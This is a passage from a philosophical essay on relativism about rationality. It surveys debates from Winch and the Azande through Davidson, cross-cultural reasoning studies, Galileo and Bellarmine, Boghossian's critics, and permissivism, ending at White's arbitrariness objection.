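The British philosopher Peter Winch objected to Evans-Pritchard's treatment of the Azande in "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964). Evans-Pritchard had written that witches, as the Azande conceive them, cannot exist, because the scientific view agrees with reality. Winch replied that we can separate the real from the unreal only within some language and way of life, and that science is just one of these. He held that standards of rationality differ between societies, and that we should judge a belief by the standards of the society in which people hold it. He also thought the Azande never meant their ideas about witchcraft as a theory, so a European who, like Evans-Pritchard, pushes those ideas into a contradiction has misunderstood them.

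The comparison only partly fits, because the Azande wanted to know who had killed their relatives and acted on the answer. Dennis and Rooke defend Winch by arguing that measuring a people's beliefs against science gets in the way of understanding them. Anthropologists often do well to avoid such measuring, but we can understand what someone means by consulting an oracle and then ask whether the oracle is reliable.

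In *Some problems about rationality* (1967), the political theorist Steven Lukes gave a more general reply. He argues that if a society's standards differed completely from ours, we could never find out. His ally Martin Hollis explained why with the idea of a bridgehead, a small stock of shared beliefs from which translation can begin. An anthropologist who doesn't know the language has to start with words like "rain", "chicken" and "no", rather than "witch" or "soul". She learns these first words by matching what people say to what she and they can both see. This works only if the speakers mostly say what is true in such cases and don't usually assert and deny the same thing at once. Without these assumptions, she has no reason to prefer one translation to another.

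Lukes adds that people would be unable to tell each other anything or draw any conclusions if they could not see that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. He concludes that truth and elementary logic are standards for every society that has a language. Each society also has its own standards for what may be said and when. The Nuer, another people Evans-Pritchard studied, say that twins are birds. We need to know their religious ideas to make sense of this, since they associate both twins and birds with Spirit. But Lukes thinks we must judge beliefs by the universal standards as well as the local ones.

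Winch was closer to this position than his critics sometimes suggest. In *Different cultures, different rationalities*, Lukes quotes him as accepting that we must be able to check our ideas against something independent, since otherwise we fall into "an extreme Protagoran relativism". The ancient Greek Protagoras held that man is the measure of all things. Winch also accepted that a demand for consistency limits how foreign a way of thinking can be and still be intelligible. But he held that we have to study a people's life to learn what counts as consistency for them.

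Barry Barnes and David Bloor, two sociologists of science, rejected the bridgehead, the basic beliefs and rules of logic that all cultures supposedly share. They argued that simple beliefs about observable things vary between cultures, and that even logicians agree on very little. French accepts that the laws of logic are not fixed but denies that relativism follows, because the unorthodox logic that suits the Azande may suit physicists equally well.

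Even if the bridgehead argument succeeds, it establishes only some agreement about what is in plain view and some respect for consistency. An anthropologist can translate "the chicken died" without agreeing that a dead chicken identifies a murderer, so the argument cannot rule out rival standards about oracles, scripture or statistics.

### Davidson's charity and Stich's doubts

The American philosopher Donald Davidson took the argument further in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). He pointed out that we have to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says "look at that handsome yawl". He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use the word "yawl" for ketches. To decide which, you have to assume that he is right about most other things, such as that there is a boat and that it has two masts. Davidson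 called this assumption charity, and thought we cannot interpret anyone without it. If your interpretation makes your friend wrong about nearly everything, you have probably misinterpreted him. Davidson concluded that we could never have good reason to think that people speak a language but hold a wholly different view of the world. He added that this does not show that everybody shares a single scheme, because he thought the idea of a scheme was itself confused.

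Stephen Stich objected in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) that people often reason badly and we still have no trouble understanding or translating what they say. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, 142 students read about Linda, who is outspoken, bright and concerned about discrimination, and judged whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent of the students chose it.

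Stich thinks we find others intelligible to the extent that they resemble us. We might find it hard to describe people who reasoned very differently, but that would be a limit on our powers of description, and they might manage quite well. His objection works against anyone who hopes to prove, without studying people, that all human beings reason correctly. But the Linda experiment is not an example of a rival standard. Many people who make the mistake are embarrassed when someone explains it, which suggests that they broke a rule they already accepted. To find out whether other people accept different rules, we have to study them.

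### Experiments on reasoning across cultures

The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria travelled to Central Asia in 1931 and 1932 and gave simple logical problems to peasants, many of them illiterate. In the best-known problem, he told them that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there are. One man replied that he had seen a black bear and never any others, and that each place has its own animals. Such answers were common among people who had never been to school, especially for problems about unfamiliar things. People with even a year or two of schooling usually gave the expected answer.

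Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found much the same in Liberia. Scribner told a Kpelle farmer that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, then asked whether Mr Smith is a Kpelle man. The farmer said that he could not answer because he did not know Mr Smith. He explained that if you know a person you can answer questions about him, and if you do not, it is hard. This explanation is itself reasoning from a general rule to a particular case. The farmer could evidently reason from premises, but he did not want to draw conclusions about a stranger from premises someone had just given him, which is usually sensible.

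Scribner and Cole then studied several hundred of the Vai, another Liberian people, for *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981). The Vai learn their own script outside school, so the researchers could separate the effects of reading from those of schooling. Schooling improved performance on the logical problems, but knowing the Vai script did not. Schoolchildren get a lot of practice at answering questions whose premises they are not supposed to dispute. In 2005 Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris reported that unschooled adults in Brazil reasoned much more accurately when asked to imagine that the premises described another planet. These adults are unlikely to have acquired a new standard of reasoning in an afternoon.

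"Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction" (1999), by Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett, posed a more direct challenge. It suggested that Chinese people tend to look for some truth on both sides of a contradiction, while Americans tend to choose a side. In one study, a few dozen Chinese and American students read about a conflict between mothers and daughters and commented on it. In about 72 per cent of the Chinese responses, students found fault or merit on both sides, compared with 26 per cent of the American ones. In another study, students rated the plausibility of pairs of research findings that seemed to conflict. Some saw only one finding from each pair, and others saw both. Americans who saw both were more confident of the more plausible finding than those who saw it alone. Chinese students who saw both gave more moderate ratings, and found the less plausible finding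 more credible than those who saw it alone.

Few of these conflicts were logical contradictions. A mother and a daughter can both be partly at fault, and two surveys can support different conclusions without either being false. If anything, the American response to the paired findings is stranger, since evidence against a claim should not normally make us more confident of it. The results have also held up poorly. Hugo Mercier and colleagues (2015) re-examined two of the experiments, added a new one, and found that their Eastern and Western participants responded to contradiction in similar ways.

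Larger recent studies have mostly found differences of degree. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) showed 10,195 people in 24 countries some impressive-sounding nonsense, attributed either to a scientist or to a spiritual guru. About 76 per cent rated the scientist's nonsense at or above the middle of the credibility scale, and 55 per cent did so for the guru's. The scientist was rated more credible in every country, though the gap was smaller among religious people. Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2025) asked about 3,500 people in twelve countries, including members of indigenous communities in the Amazon, how they would make everyday decisions. In every society most people preferred their own intuition or deliberation to advice from friends or a crowd. The second study concerned decisions more than beliefs, and both studies sampled people living now, many of them schooled and familiar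 with science.

The people in these experiments differ in their habits, including how willing they are to reason from premises they cannot check, how readily they look for a compromise, and whom they trust. The experiments provide little evidence that any group rejects an elementary rule of logic. But they do not show what happens when thoughtful people who share such rules disagree about which sources of evidence apply to a question.

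### Galileo and the Cardinal

Soon after publishing his first telescopic discoveries in 1610, Galileo began to argue publicly that the earth goes round the sun. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, the leading theologian in Rome, held that Scripture says otherwise. The American philosopher Richard Rorty, who rejected the label of relativist, argued that the two men worked within different "grids", which determined what could count as evidence about the planets. Telescopic observations counted in Galileo's grid and Scripture counted in Bellarmine's, and Rorty saw no neutral way to choose between the grids.

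Boghossian replied in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) that the case involved only one epistemic system. Bellarmine used his eyes to see that the sun was shining or the moon half full, so he could hardly deny that eyesight applies to the heavens. It would be arbitrary to let Scripture overrule observation about the sky and nowhere else. Boghossian therefore concluded that Bellarmine's trust in the Bible was a surprising theory about the world, reached by the same basic standards that we use, rather than a basic standard itself.

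Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021), in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*, show that the history fits neither reading well. Bellarmine did look through the telescope, though Boghossian repeats the story that he refused, and he also consulted the Jesuit astronomers and accepted what they reported. Galileo accepted that the Bible is the word of God and cannot be false. They agreed that observation and an inspired reading of Scripture are both sources of evidence, and that a proof from experience could force us to reinterpret a biblical passage. Bellarmine wrote in a letter of 1615 that if there were a true demonstration that the earth circles the sun, we would have to say that we had not understood the passages that seem to deny it, though he added that "none has been shown to me".

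He was right about that. Galileo had seen that Venus goes through phases like the moon's, which was evidence against the traditional system. But the phases also fitted Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles a stationary earth. Galileo trusted that further discoveries would settle the matter, and urged the Church not to commit itself to a reading of Scripture on any question that observation might one day decide. Bellarmine appealed instead to the Council of Trent's rule that in matters of faith one must follow the agreed interpretation of the Church Fathers. He answered the objection that astronomy is not a matter of faith by saying that everything in the Bible is, because God is the speaker. He wrote that it would be heresy, for example, to deny that Abraham had two sons.

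Each man accepted some version of the other's rule, but they disagreed about which one applied. Neither could defend his choice without begging the question. Galileo relied on the future success of astronomy, although its reach was in dispute, while Bellarmine relied on a reading of Scripture that Galileo had put in doubt. Vanrie and Van Dyck conclude that the tradition Galileo and Bellarmine shared did not determine how to handle this new situation, and that their two ways of extending it were equally rational. They still think some responses would have been irrational, such as Bellarmine ignoring the telescope altogether.

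This is a better case for Rivals than the Azande's supposed logic, because the disagreement remains after a careful look at what each side believed. But it gives Parity only limited support. One can accept that Galileo and Bellarmine were equally rational in 1615 without thinking that all coherent standards are equally good, or even that no standard is absolute. Vanrie and Van Dyck allow that it might be an absolute fact that both procedures were rational. An absolutist could also say that the evidence was inconclusive and that both men should have suspended judgement. Vanrie and Van Dyck reply that each man denied that the other's evidence was relevant at all, so they were not weighing the same evidence differently. That describes the disagreement accurately, but it does not show that both men were right about what was relevant.

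### No neutrality, therefore relativism

Harvey Siegel, a critic of relativism, has set out the argument that people often draw from this dispute, and calls it "No Neutrality, Therefore Relativism". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the example is Galileo's claim to have seen moons (he had found four around Jupiter):

1. The dispute about the moons has a non-relative resolution only if there is a neutral standard for judging between the parties' standards.
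2. There is no such neutral standard.
3. So the dispute has no non-relative resolution.
4. So relativism about rationality is true.

The last step does not follow without a further premise, such as that no standard is absolutely correct when a dispute about standards has no neutral resolution. Without this premise, one party's standard might be correct even though the other party will never accept any argument for it. The gap is easy to miss because "resolution" can mean either a procedure that would bring the two sides to agree or a correct answer to the question that divides them. The lack of neutral ground may prevent the first, but we need a separate argument to show that it rules out the second.

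Steven Hales argues for relativism by elimination. He imagines a philosopher of mind and a Catholic disagreeing about the soul, with the philosopher relying on philosophical argument and the Catholic on the Catechism. They can keep arguing until one of them gives in, look for a compromise, discover that they were using words differently, become sceptics, or become relativists. Hales argues that the first three will fail in a dispute of this kind and that scepticism amounts to "throwing in the towel". That leaves relativism, which lets both parties keep their beliefs.

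Carter objects that a belief can end a dispute without being true. Two brothers who quarrel over which of them broke a window may make peace by agreeing that the wind did it. He also thinks Hales dismisses scepticism too quickly, because sometimes we have no good grounds for an answer, even if giving up on the question may be disappointing. Hales has at most shown that relativism would be comfortable for the two parties to believe. The missing premise still needs support, and the history of astronomy cannot supply it, because the premise is about what follows from a deadlock, not whether deadlocks occur.

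### Are possible rivals enough?

The search for people who really reason by rival standards may have been unnecessary. If the point is only that coherence does not single out one standard, an imaginary example is enough. Otto's rule is coherent, and philosophers can also describe bizarre but coherent ways of assigning probabilities.

Boghossian thinks we need more than this before we should doubt our own standards. In *The Paradox Resolved*, a chapter of *Fear of Knowledge*, he argues that we can normally use our epistemic system to work out which standards are correct, and that we lose this ability only when we have legitimate reason to doubt the system. To have such a reason, we would have to meet an actual, coherent and fundamentally different alternative with an impressive track record. This seems reasonable, since a detective should take notice if a witness contradicts her theory, but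 not merely because such a witness could exist. By this test, Otto gives us no reason to doubt our standards, and the poison oracle gives us little.

A relativist will ask whose standards decide that a track record is impressive, since we would judge the oracle's record by induction and the Azande would excuse its failures by appealing to their beliefs about taboos and witchcraft. The question is fair, but it raises Circularity again, and it would be just as fair if the Azande had never existed. Real rivals make it more vivid that we might have had different standards, but they don't make ours any harder to justify without a circle. If Vera had been born in a Zande village in 1900, she would probably have trusted the oracle as naturally as she now expects bread to nourish her.

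## What it means to say that rationality is relative

A relativist would say that Vera's trust in the oracle would then have been rational relative to the system she had grown up with. It is hard to explain what this means. When we call a belief rational, we may be referring to a system without mentioning it, or the system may be involved in some other way. Boghossian argued in *Fear of Knowledge* that no version of the relativist's claim is coherent. If he is right, people who think that no standard is absolutely correct will need some view other than relativism to make sense of their position.

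### Boghossian's three theses

Boghossian (2007), in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, breaks relativism about rationality into three theses:

1. There are no absolute facts about which beliefs a piece of evidence justifies.
2. If a person's judgements about justification are to have any chance of being true, we must not read "this evidence justifies that belief" at face value. We must read it as "according to the system that I accept, this evidence justifies that belief".
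3. There are many fundamentally different systems, and no facts that make any of them more correct than the others.

Boghossian rejects the package but takes its attractions seriously. In *Epistemic Relativism*, he explains that facts about justification would be facts about how we ought to think, and that it is puzzling how the world could contain an "ought" that binds people who have never heard of it. He also finds some force in Circularity and Rivals, since we could investigate such facts only from within some epistemic system, and people seem to have had incompatible ones.

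Relativists can also point to physics. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the fields. Physicists hold that there is no further fact about whether she is really moving, and this isn't considered a defect in physics. We only need to state or assume a frame of reference. Boghossian's relativist proposes a similar reform for talk about justification, with epistemic systems in place of frames of reference.

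### The case against them

Suppose Vera tells Otto that his belief about the next loaf is unjustified. According to the relativist, all she can truly say is that it is unjustified according to the system she accepts. Otto, who is not an inductivist, already knows this and agrees. Her original remark implied that he ought to give up the belief, but the new one only describes what follows from a system, so even someone who rejects the system can agree with it. Similarly, we can all agree that Genghis Khan's values permitted massacres for political ends without thinking that anyone may carry one out. Boghossian calls this the Normativity Problem.

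The comparison with physics fails at the same point. Kusch explains Boghossian's reasoning in *Boghossian on Epistemological and Moral Relativism*: physicists replaced "moves" with a new notion, "moves relative to a frame", and no longer needed the old one. But "according to my system, his belief is unjustified" still contains the claim that his belief is unjustified, which the relativist had objected to.

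Boghossian's next objection concerns the systems themselves, which seem to consist of general principles, such as that a long and varied record justifies expecting more of the same. These principles are claims of the same kind as Vera's remark about Otto, only more general. If her remark is false because there are no absolute facts about justification, then the principles are false too, and it is hard to see how anyone could accept principles they believe to be false. The relativist might say instead that her remark is incomplete, like "Tom is taller than". But then the principles are also incomplete, and we cannot accept an incomplete claim. We cannot complete them by adding "according to my system", because the system consists of those same incomplete principles.

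The third thesis, that no system is more correct than any other, faces a difficulty of its own. In Vera's system, the bread's record justifies her in expecting the next loaf to nourish her. Suppose a cautious neighbour's system includes the claim that the record does not justify this. If there are no absolute facts about justification, Boghossian argues, then Vera's principle is false and her neighbour's denial of it is true. The neighbour's system would then be more correct on this point, which contradicts the thesis. The argument works against a relativist who treats unrelativised claims as simply false. A relativist could avoid it by holding that the denial, like the principle, is true or false only relative to a system, but she would then have to explain what relative truth is.

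### Instructions, self-reference and approval

The American philosopher Gideon Rosen considered how a stubborn relativist might answer. He suggested that to accept a system is to commit oneself to instructions, such as "If you have this evidence, believe that!", rather than to believe its principles. Instructions are neither true nor false, so the relativist can accept a system without believing anything untrue.

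Boghossian had already considered instructions and found them too demanding. Feathers and a hole under the fence may entitle a farmer to believe that a fox took his hens, but they do not oblige him to form any view. Rosen would change the instruction to "either believe it or suspend judgement". Boghossian replies that this is still an order, because suspending judgement involves considering the question, and the farmer is free to ignore it. This difficulty seems minor, since a relativist could presumably let a system contain permissions as well as orders.

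It is harder to say what makes an instruction a standard of reasoning rather than a moral rule or advice on how to feel comfortable. Rosen answers that people accept a standard of reasoning because they think it leads to true beliefs, and are committed to dropping it if they find that it does not. Boghossian doubts that small children have any such commitment, though they certainly reason. More seriously, if people accept instructions on these grounds, one instruction can be more correct than another because it leads to the truth and the other does not, so Rosen's relativist would have to give up the third thesis.

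Rosen also tried to solve the Normativity Problem by suggesting that accepting an instruction gives a person a reason to follow it. Boghossian replies that a man who has resolved to rid the world of fair-haired men does not thereby have even a slight reason to do so. Rosen falls back on the claim that we must not commit ourselves to an instruction and then fail to follow it. But Otto could meet this requirement by dropping any instruction as soon as it became inconvenient. The requirement also appears to be absolute. A relativist about belief can accept absolute requirements on action, but the puzzle about where an "ought" could come from applies to those too.

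Ram Neta's *In Defense of Epistemic Relativism* (2007) makes a different proposal, that principles can be true without being absolute if each one refers to the system it belongs to. One of Vera's principles would be "according to this very system, a good record justifies expecting more of the same". This is trivially true, so she can accept it without claiming that a good record absolutely justifies anything. Boghossian objects that "according to this very system, a good record justifies expecting the opposite" is just as true, so Vera would have to accept Otto's principles along with her own.

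Neta compares his view with grammar. The same string of sounds can be grammatical in one dialect and not in another, and speakers are still guided by the grammar of their own. Boghossian objects that mere sounds are neither grammatical nor ungrammatical, just as pushing a piece of wood across a table is neither legal nor illegal until it is a move in a game. Even if he is wrong about that, the comparison does not fit the case well, because Vera thinks Otto is making a mistake about bread, not speaking another dialect.

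Kusch answers the Normativity Problem by saying that when Vera calls Otto's belief unjustified, she implies something about her system and expresses her approval of it. Otto can agree about what the system implies, but he doesn't share her approval, so they still disagree. This answer helps, though its main idea comes from expressivism, a rival to relativism.

He also denies that ordinary principles are incomplete, like half a sentence. If someone asks Vera by whose standards Otto's belief is unjustified, she will probably say "ours, of course", without having wondered whether ours are the only correct ones. People before Galileo used the word "moves" well without having decided whether motion was absolute. In the same way, Vera can accept a principle and reason with it while leaving the philosophical question open. This seems right about Vera, but the relativist has already answered that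 question and still has to say what she herself accepts when she accepts a principle.

Kusch, in *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*, adds that absolutists have epistemic systems too, so if relativists must mention theirs whenever they call a belief justified, absolutists must do the same. This is less convincing, because Boghossian's relativist has to mention her system on the grounds that there are no facts about whether a belief is simply justified. An absolutist thinks there are such facts, and so can call a belief justified without mentioning a system.

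### Truth that depends on the assessor

Wright (2008), in *Fear of relativism?*, argues that relativists should never have accepted the second thesis. He distinguishes between judging by a standard and judging that the standard requires a certain judgement. A priest who declares a couple's marriage invalid under church law is judging by that law. An atheist who has studied church law may agree that it requires this verdict and still consider the couple married. Vera judges by induction when she calls Otto's belief unjustified, while Otto can judge only that induction requires her to call it that. Boghossian's second thesis treats everyone as though they were in the atheist's position, which is why "unjustified" loses its force.

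John MacFarlane instead leaves the sentence as it is and treats its truth as relative. Tanesini (2017), in *Epistemic relativism*, names him and Max Kölbel as the most prominent defenders of the idea that truth in this area depends on the context of assessment. The relevant standards are then those of whoever is assessing the claim, who need not be the person who made it.

Suppose that on Monday Vera says, "Otto's belief about the next loaf is unjustified," without referring to any system, even implicitly. Her remark is true by inductive standards and false by counter-inductive ones. Otto therefore rejects what Vera asserts, which he could not do if she were only describing her own system. If Vera becomes a counter-inductivist on Friday, she must then say that her remark on Monday was false, although nothing about Otto, the bread or the words has changed. If she had been describing the system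 she accepted on Monday, the remark would still be true.

Boghossian doubts that this amounts to real disagreement. If a woman in New York says "it is hot" and a man in Chicago says "it is not hot", we could invent a theory on which he denies exactly what she asserts, but they would still not be disagreeing in any interesting way. He also wonders what there is to accept or reject. If we find "it was hot" on a blackboard, we need to know where and when before we can say whether it is true. Baghramian and Coliva are dissatisfied with both Boghossian's and MacFarlane's formulations of relativism.

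The comparison with the weather isn't quite fair to MacFarlane, because the man in Chicago can believe everything the woman in New York believes about the weather, whereas Otto cannot adopt Vera's verdict on his belief without giving up his own verdict. But this might only show that their attitudes clash, as they would if one wanted the window open and the other wanted it shut. MacFarlane also needs the claim that Otto and Vera disagree about whether something is true.

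Wright himself objects that relative truth is no use when the standards are general principles. If Vera's remark is only relatively true, so are the principles behind it, and we can ask what they are true relative to. If the answer is further principles, the same question arises again. If each principle is true relative to itself, then every principle is relatively true. The relativist's best answer is that principles are true relative to the standards a person actually accepts.

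But suppose that Vera comes across a new principle, such as one about how far to trust dreams, and that nothing in her system bears on it. The relativist holds that she is free to accept it. To accept a principle is to take it to be true, yet this one is not true relative to her present standards, since they do not support it. She must therefore be taking it to be true in some other, more ordinary sense. Wright concludes that if we need this ordinary sense for principles, we can also use it for remarks about Otto, and relative truth becomes unnecessary. Philosophers who are not relativists have long defended the idea that remains, that nothing rationally compels us to accept our basic standards.

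Kusch replies that a principle is relatively false only if the system counts against it, and Vera's system counts neither for nor against the new one. Her community can decide whether the new principle makes inquiry easier, fits with what they already believe and suits their values and interests. He isn't troubled by the regress of standards either, because people always judge in the light of precedents, which rested on earlier precedents, and nobody needs to trace them back to a beginning. This answers Wright's objection as he stated it. But a community that adopts a principle because it suits their interests may be adopting it on grounds that have nothing to do with truth, which is the charge made in the Arbitrariness step.

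### Can a relativist give reasons for relativism?

An older objection is that relativism refutes itself. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates examines Protagoras's view that whatever a person believes is true for that person. Most people believe that Protagoras is wrong, so he has to admit that his view is false for them.

Lockie (2003), in *Relativism and Reflexivity*, gives a more careful version. Suppose that nothing is true from every perspective. Then people with any perspective could truly say, "nothing that is true from here is true from everywhere". That statement would be true from every perspective, which contradicts the supposition. A relativist can make her own doctrine the single exception, or say that it too is true only for relativists. Lockie argues that the second answer only postpones the difficulty. If she says that relativism is true for her, we can ask whether that is true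 for everyone or only for her, and the same question will arise about her next answer.

A relativist about rationality need not be a relativist about everything, so she can consistently say that it is absolutely true that rationality is relative. She faces a problem when someone asks why they should believe it. If her reasons justify relativism absolutely, then at least one belief is absolutely justified and relativism is false. If they justify it only relative to her own system, an absolutist may see no reason to care.

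According to Kusch, in *Relativism in the Philosophy of Science*, Boghossian himself finds this argument unconvincing. Relativists and absolutists usually come from the same community and reason in much the same way. A relativist who argues from the difficulty of justifying induction uses logic and evidence that her opponents accept, as people normally do in an argument. If her argument is good by those standards, her opponents have a reason to take it seriously. She may be unable to persuade someone with a very different system, but an absolutist may be unable to as well.

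In a 2003 paper, Boghossian reformulated the objection to get round this reply, though he did not repeat this version in *Fear of Knowledge*. He argued that if there are no higher facts about which principles are correct, a community can adopt whatever principles support what it wants to believe, and nobody can blame it for doing so. It could even adopt principles that count against relativism. Kusch answers that communities do not adopt principles this way, because their members have to convince one another and start from beliefs and principles they already have. He adds that a group that chose principles to suit its wishes would not be an epistemic community.

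The first part of this answer describes fairly well how people change their standards. But the last part looks like a requirement on every epistemic community, whatever its members accept, and that is hard to distinguish from an absolute standard. Kusch could say that he is only explaining what "epistemic" means. He would then face BonJour's objection to Strawson, since a group of wishful thinkers might ask why they should want to be epistemic.

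### None absolutely correct, or all equally good?

Even if relativists can answer all these objections, they have defended only half of Parity. The other half is equal validity, the claim that rival systems are all equally good. People often treat the two halves as the same claim. Another essay called *Epistemic Relativism* argues that if standards are relative and none is absolute, then "no epistemic standard is any better or any worse than any other". Proportioning our beliefs to the evidence would then be no better than believing the third thing we consider every Wednesday. Since this is absurd, the essay counts it as a reason to reject relativism.

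If there is no absolute scale for ranking epistemic systems, it does not follow that they are all equally good. Motion works the same way. There is no absolute fact about whether a passenger asleep on a moving train is going faster than a cow in a field. This does not mean that they are moving at the same speed, because that would also be an absolute fact about their speeds. The passenger is faster relative to the field, and the cow is faster relative to the train. Similarly, to call two epistemic systems equally good is already to rank them, and for a relativist any ranking is relative to some standard.

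Kusch separates several claims that people confuse. Two of them are that our standards rest only on local and changeable causes, and that we can rank systems only by relying on some system. These are weaker than the claims that all systems are equally valid and that nobody can legitimately judge a system from outside it. Kusch calls positions that emphasise the two stronger claims "vulgar relativism", and reports that most self-declared relativists reject both claims. They can therefore criticise other cultures and learn from them.

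People often accuse the Edinburgh sociologists Barnes and Bloor of holding equal validity, but in 1982 they wrote that their postulate was "not that all beliefs are equally true or equally false". They proposed that sociologists should look for the causes of every belief's credibility, whether or not they share the belief. A historian would then have to explain why chemists came to believe in oxygen, as well as why earlier chemists had believed in phlogiston, and could not simply say that oxygen exists. One can adopt this method without thinking that the two theories are equally good. But Barnes and Bloor also held that there are "no context-free or super-cultural norms of rationality", which critics understandably took to imply equal validity.

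In "Pragmatism, Relativism, and Irrationalism" (1980), Rorty said that nobody holds that any belief is as good as any other, except perhaps the occasional obliging first-year student. He called his own position ethnocentrism, the view that we have to judge other people's beliefs by our own community's standards because we have no others. He thought we could sincerely call their beliefs worse, but he denied that we could justify this from a standpoint outside every community. He considered it an accident of history that we reason like Galileo and not like Bellarmine, but he did not see this as a reason to stop reasoning that way.

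Relativists do not always distinguish relativism from the claim that different systems are equally valid. In his draft on Boghossian, Kusch has his relativist call our moral code one of many "equally valid" ones, although his argument does not seem to need the phrase. The phrase also exposes the relativist to an objection from Boghossian. If Vera judges that Otto's belief is unjustified, she must agree that anyone who considers it justified is mistaken. But if their systems are equally valid, Otto is not mistaken, so she has contradicted herself. A relativist who rejects equal validity can say that Otto is mistaken, adding that she is judging by her own standards and that Otto would call her mistaken by his.

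People who rank systems of standards by their own standards can still discover that someone else's are better. For example, villagers might date the spring floods by an old man's memory, while their neighbours use a written calendar. If the villagers trust their own eyes, they can see that the neighbours are right more often and conclude, by standards they already hold, that they should switch. But this kind of ranking doesn't help people choose between two systems that each come out best by their own standards.

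A relativist may now add a single absolute rule. Boghossian's example is etiquette. It is rude to slurp noodles in the West and can be rude not to in Japan, and we explain the difference by accepting everywhere that people should follow local manners. A relativist could hold that everyone ought to reason by the standards of their own community. Boghossian grants that this is coherent, but it gives up the best arguments for relativism, because one absolute "ought" is as mysterious as many. Once we allow one, it is also hard to see why we should stop at such an undemanding rule. Even if only local custom matters in etiquette, more than custom matters when we are deciding whether a medicine works.

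Philosophers still disagree about what counts as relativism. Brian Leiter, on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), questioned a report that had called the case against relativism about knowledge "overwhelming", citing Boghossian. He repeated an objection from Jason Stanley, who holds, as many philosophers now do, that justification is relative to our practical interests. On this view, a glance at the station board may be enough to justify Anna's belief about the last train on an ordinary night, but not if missing it would mean missing an operation. This does make justification relative, but if the same rule about stakes applies to everyone, it is closer to the rule about noodles than to the view that Boghossian attacks.

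A relativist who rejects absolute rules can still appeal to facts. It is an absolute fact that Otto's rule has misled him every day for thirty years, and he admits it. Vera can rank her method above his because she prefers methods that lead to true beliefs, without claiming that everyone must share this preference. Otto does seem to share it, since he wants to know whether the next loaf will kill him. Vera still has to rely on induction to complete her ranking, and Otto rejects induction, but she can use it without calling it absolute.

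## Is it arbitrary to keep a belief when another would be equally rational?

Vera may be able to use induction without calling it absolute, but according to the Arbitrariness step she would then be using it arbitrarily. Philosophers have examined this step most closely in ordinary disagreements between people whose reasoning is less odd than Otto's. Ye (2019), in *The Arbitrariness Objection Against Permissivism*, describes a murder trial in which the jurors have all carefully studied the same evidence against a man called Jack. They then find that half of them believe he is guilty and half believe he is not.

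Suppose Nora and Felix are jurors, and Nora believes Jack is guilty while Felix believes he is innocent. If Nora decides that Felix's belief is just as rational as hers, it is hard to see what reason she has to keep her own. She might keep it because she is used to it, but that has nothing to do with whether Jack killed anyone.

### Uniqueness and permissivism

Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence makes exactly one attitude to a proposition rational. If it is true, Nora or Felix has misjudged the evidence, and perhaps both have, since the evidence may require both to suspend judgement. Permissivism is the opposing view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational attitude, though not necessarily in Jack's case.

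In *Plausible Permissivism*, Titelbaum and Kopec distinguish the claim that each person has only one rational response to the evidence from the claim that this response is the same for everybody. The first claim allows that Nora might respond rationally only by believing Jack guilty, and Felix only by believing him innocent. Most permissivists defend the view that rational responses can differ between people in this way. A bolder view is that a single person can have two rational options, so that Nora could rationally have believed Jack either guilty or innocent. "Uniqueness" normally refers to the claim about everybody, which rules out both views.

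Uniqueness can also concern either plain belief or credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and it is most demanding about credence. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, imagines dirty dishes left on the counter and a few clues that point to Anne. If one person thinks it 50 to 70 per cent likely that she left them, and another 70 to 90 per cent, Uniqueness implies that at least one of them is irrational. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, makes a similar point about belief. If seeing enough black ravens makes it rational to believe that all ravens are black, a defender of Uniqueness must hold that some exact number is enough, such as 28. She doubts that being rational could let anyone recognise that number. A defender of Uniqueness might reply that the number exists and that we should forgive people who come close to it.

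Permissivists often appeal to examples. Gideon Rosen thought it obvious that reasonable people can disagree on the same evidence, as divided juries do, and as palaeontologists do about what killed the dinosaurs. Alvin Goldman has pointed out that two people rarely share all their evidence, because they have had different lives. Schoenfield replies that the evidence about dinosaurs is mostly in books and papers that every palaeontologist can read. If we counted every difference in experience as relevant, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more evidence about dinosaurs than a philosopher who has visited more grocery stores in Ohio. This seems right about dinosaurs, but Goldman's point is better for juries, because our experience of liars affects how we judge a witness. We therefore have to stipulate that Nora and Felix share all their relevant evidence.

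Permissivism is much weaker than relativism about rationality. A permissivist can say that Nora and Felix are both rational absolutely, not just relative to some system, and that a third juror, who infers Jack's guilt from his star sign, is not. On the version Ye discusses, a belief is rational if it conforms to the believer's own standard and that standard is itself rational. Several standards are rational, but many others are irrational, and a permissivist can hold that they are irrational absolutely.

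Titelbaum and Kopec apply this to Russell's poached egg. We may have to rule out the egg man's way of reasoning, along with counter-induction, but this leaves many other standards, and Uniqueness allows only one. Someone who finds Russell's conclusion intolerable therefore has no reason yet to accept Uniqueness. Some permissivists are more liberal, however, including Titelbaum himself, who defends a view on which any standard is rational if it obeys the laws of probability. This view seems to count Otto as rational. Titelbaum and Kopec suggest that someone who holds it could treat craziness as a sign of being very unusual rather than irrational, but that comes close to condemning the egg man for being in a minority.

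### White's objection

The philosopher Roger White argued in "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005) that permissivism makes our beliefs arbitrary. Ye sets out his objection in steps, which apply to Nora like this:

1. If Nora learns that believing Jack innocent would be just as rational as believing him guilty, she can keep her belief only arbitrarily.
2. It is irrational to hold a belief that one can keep only arbitrarily.
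3. So once Nora learns this, it is irrational for her to believe that Jack is guilty.
4. So permissivism is unstable, because a rational belief cannot survive the discovery that the opposite belief is equally rational.

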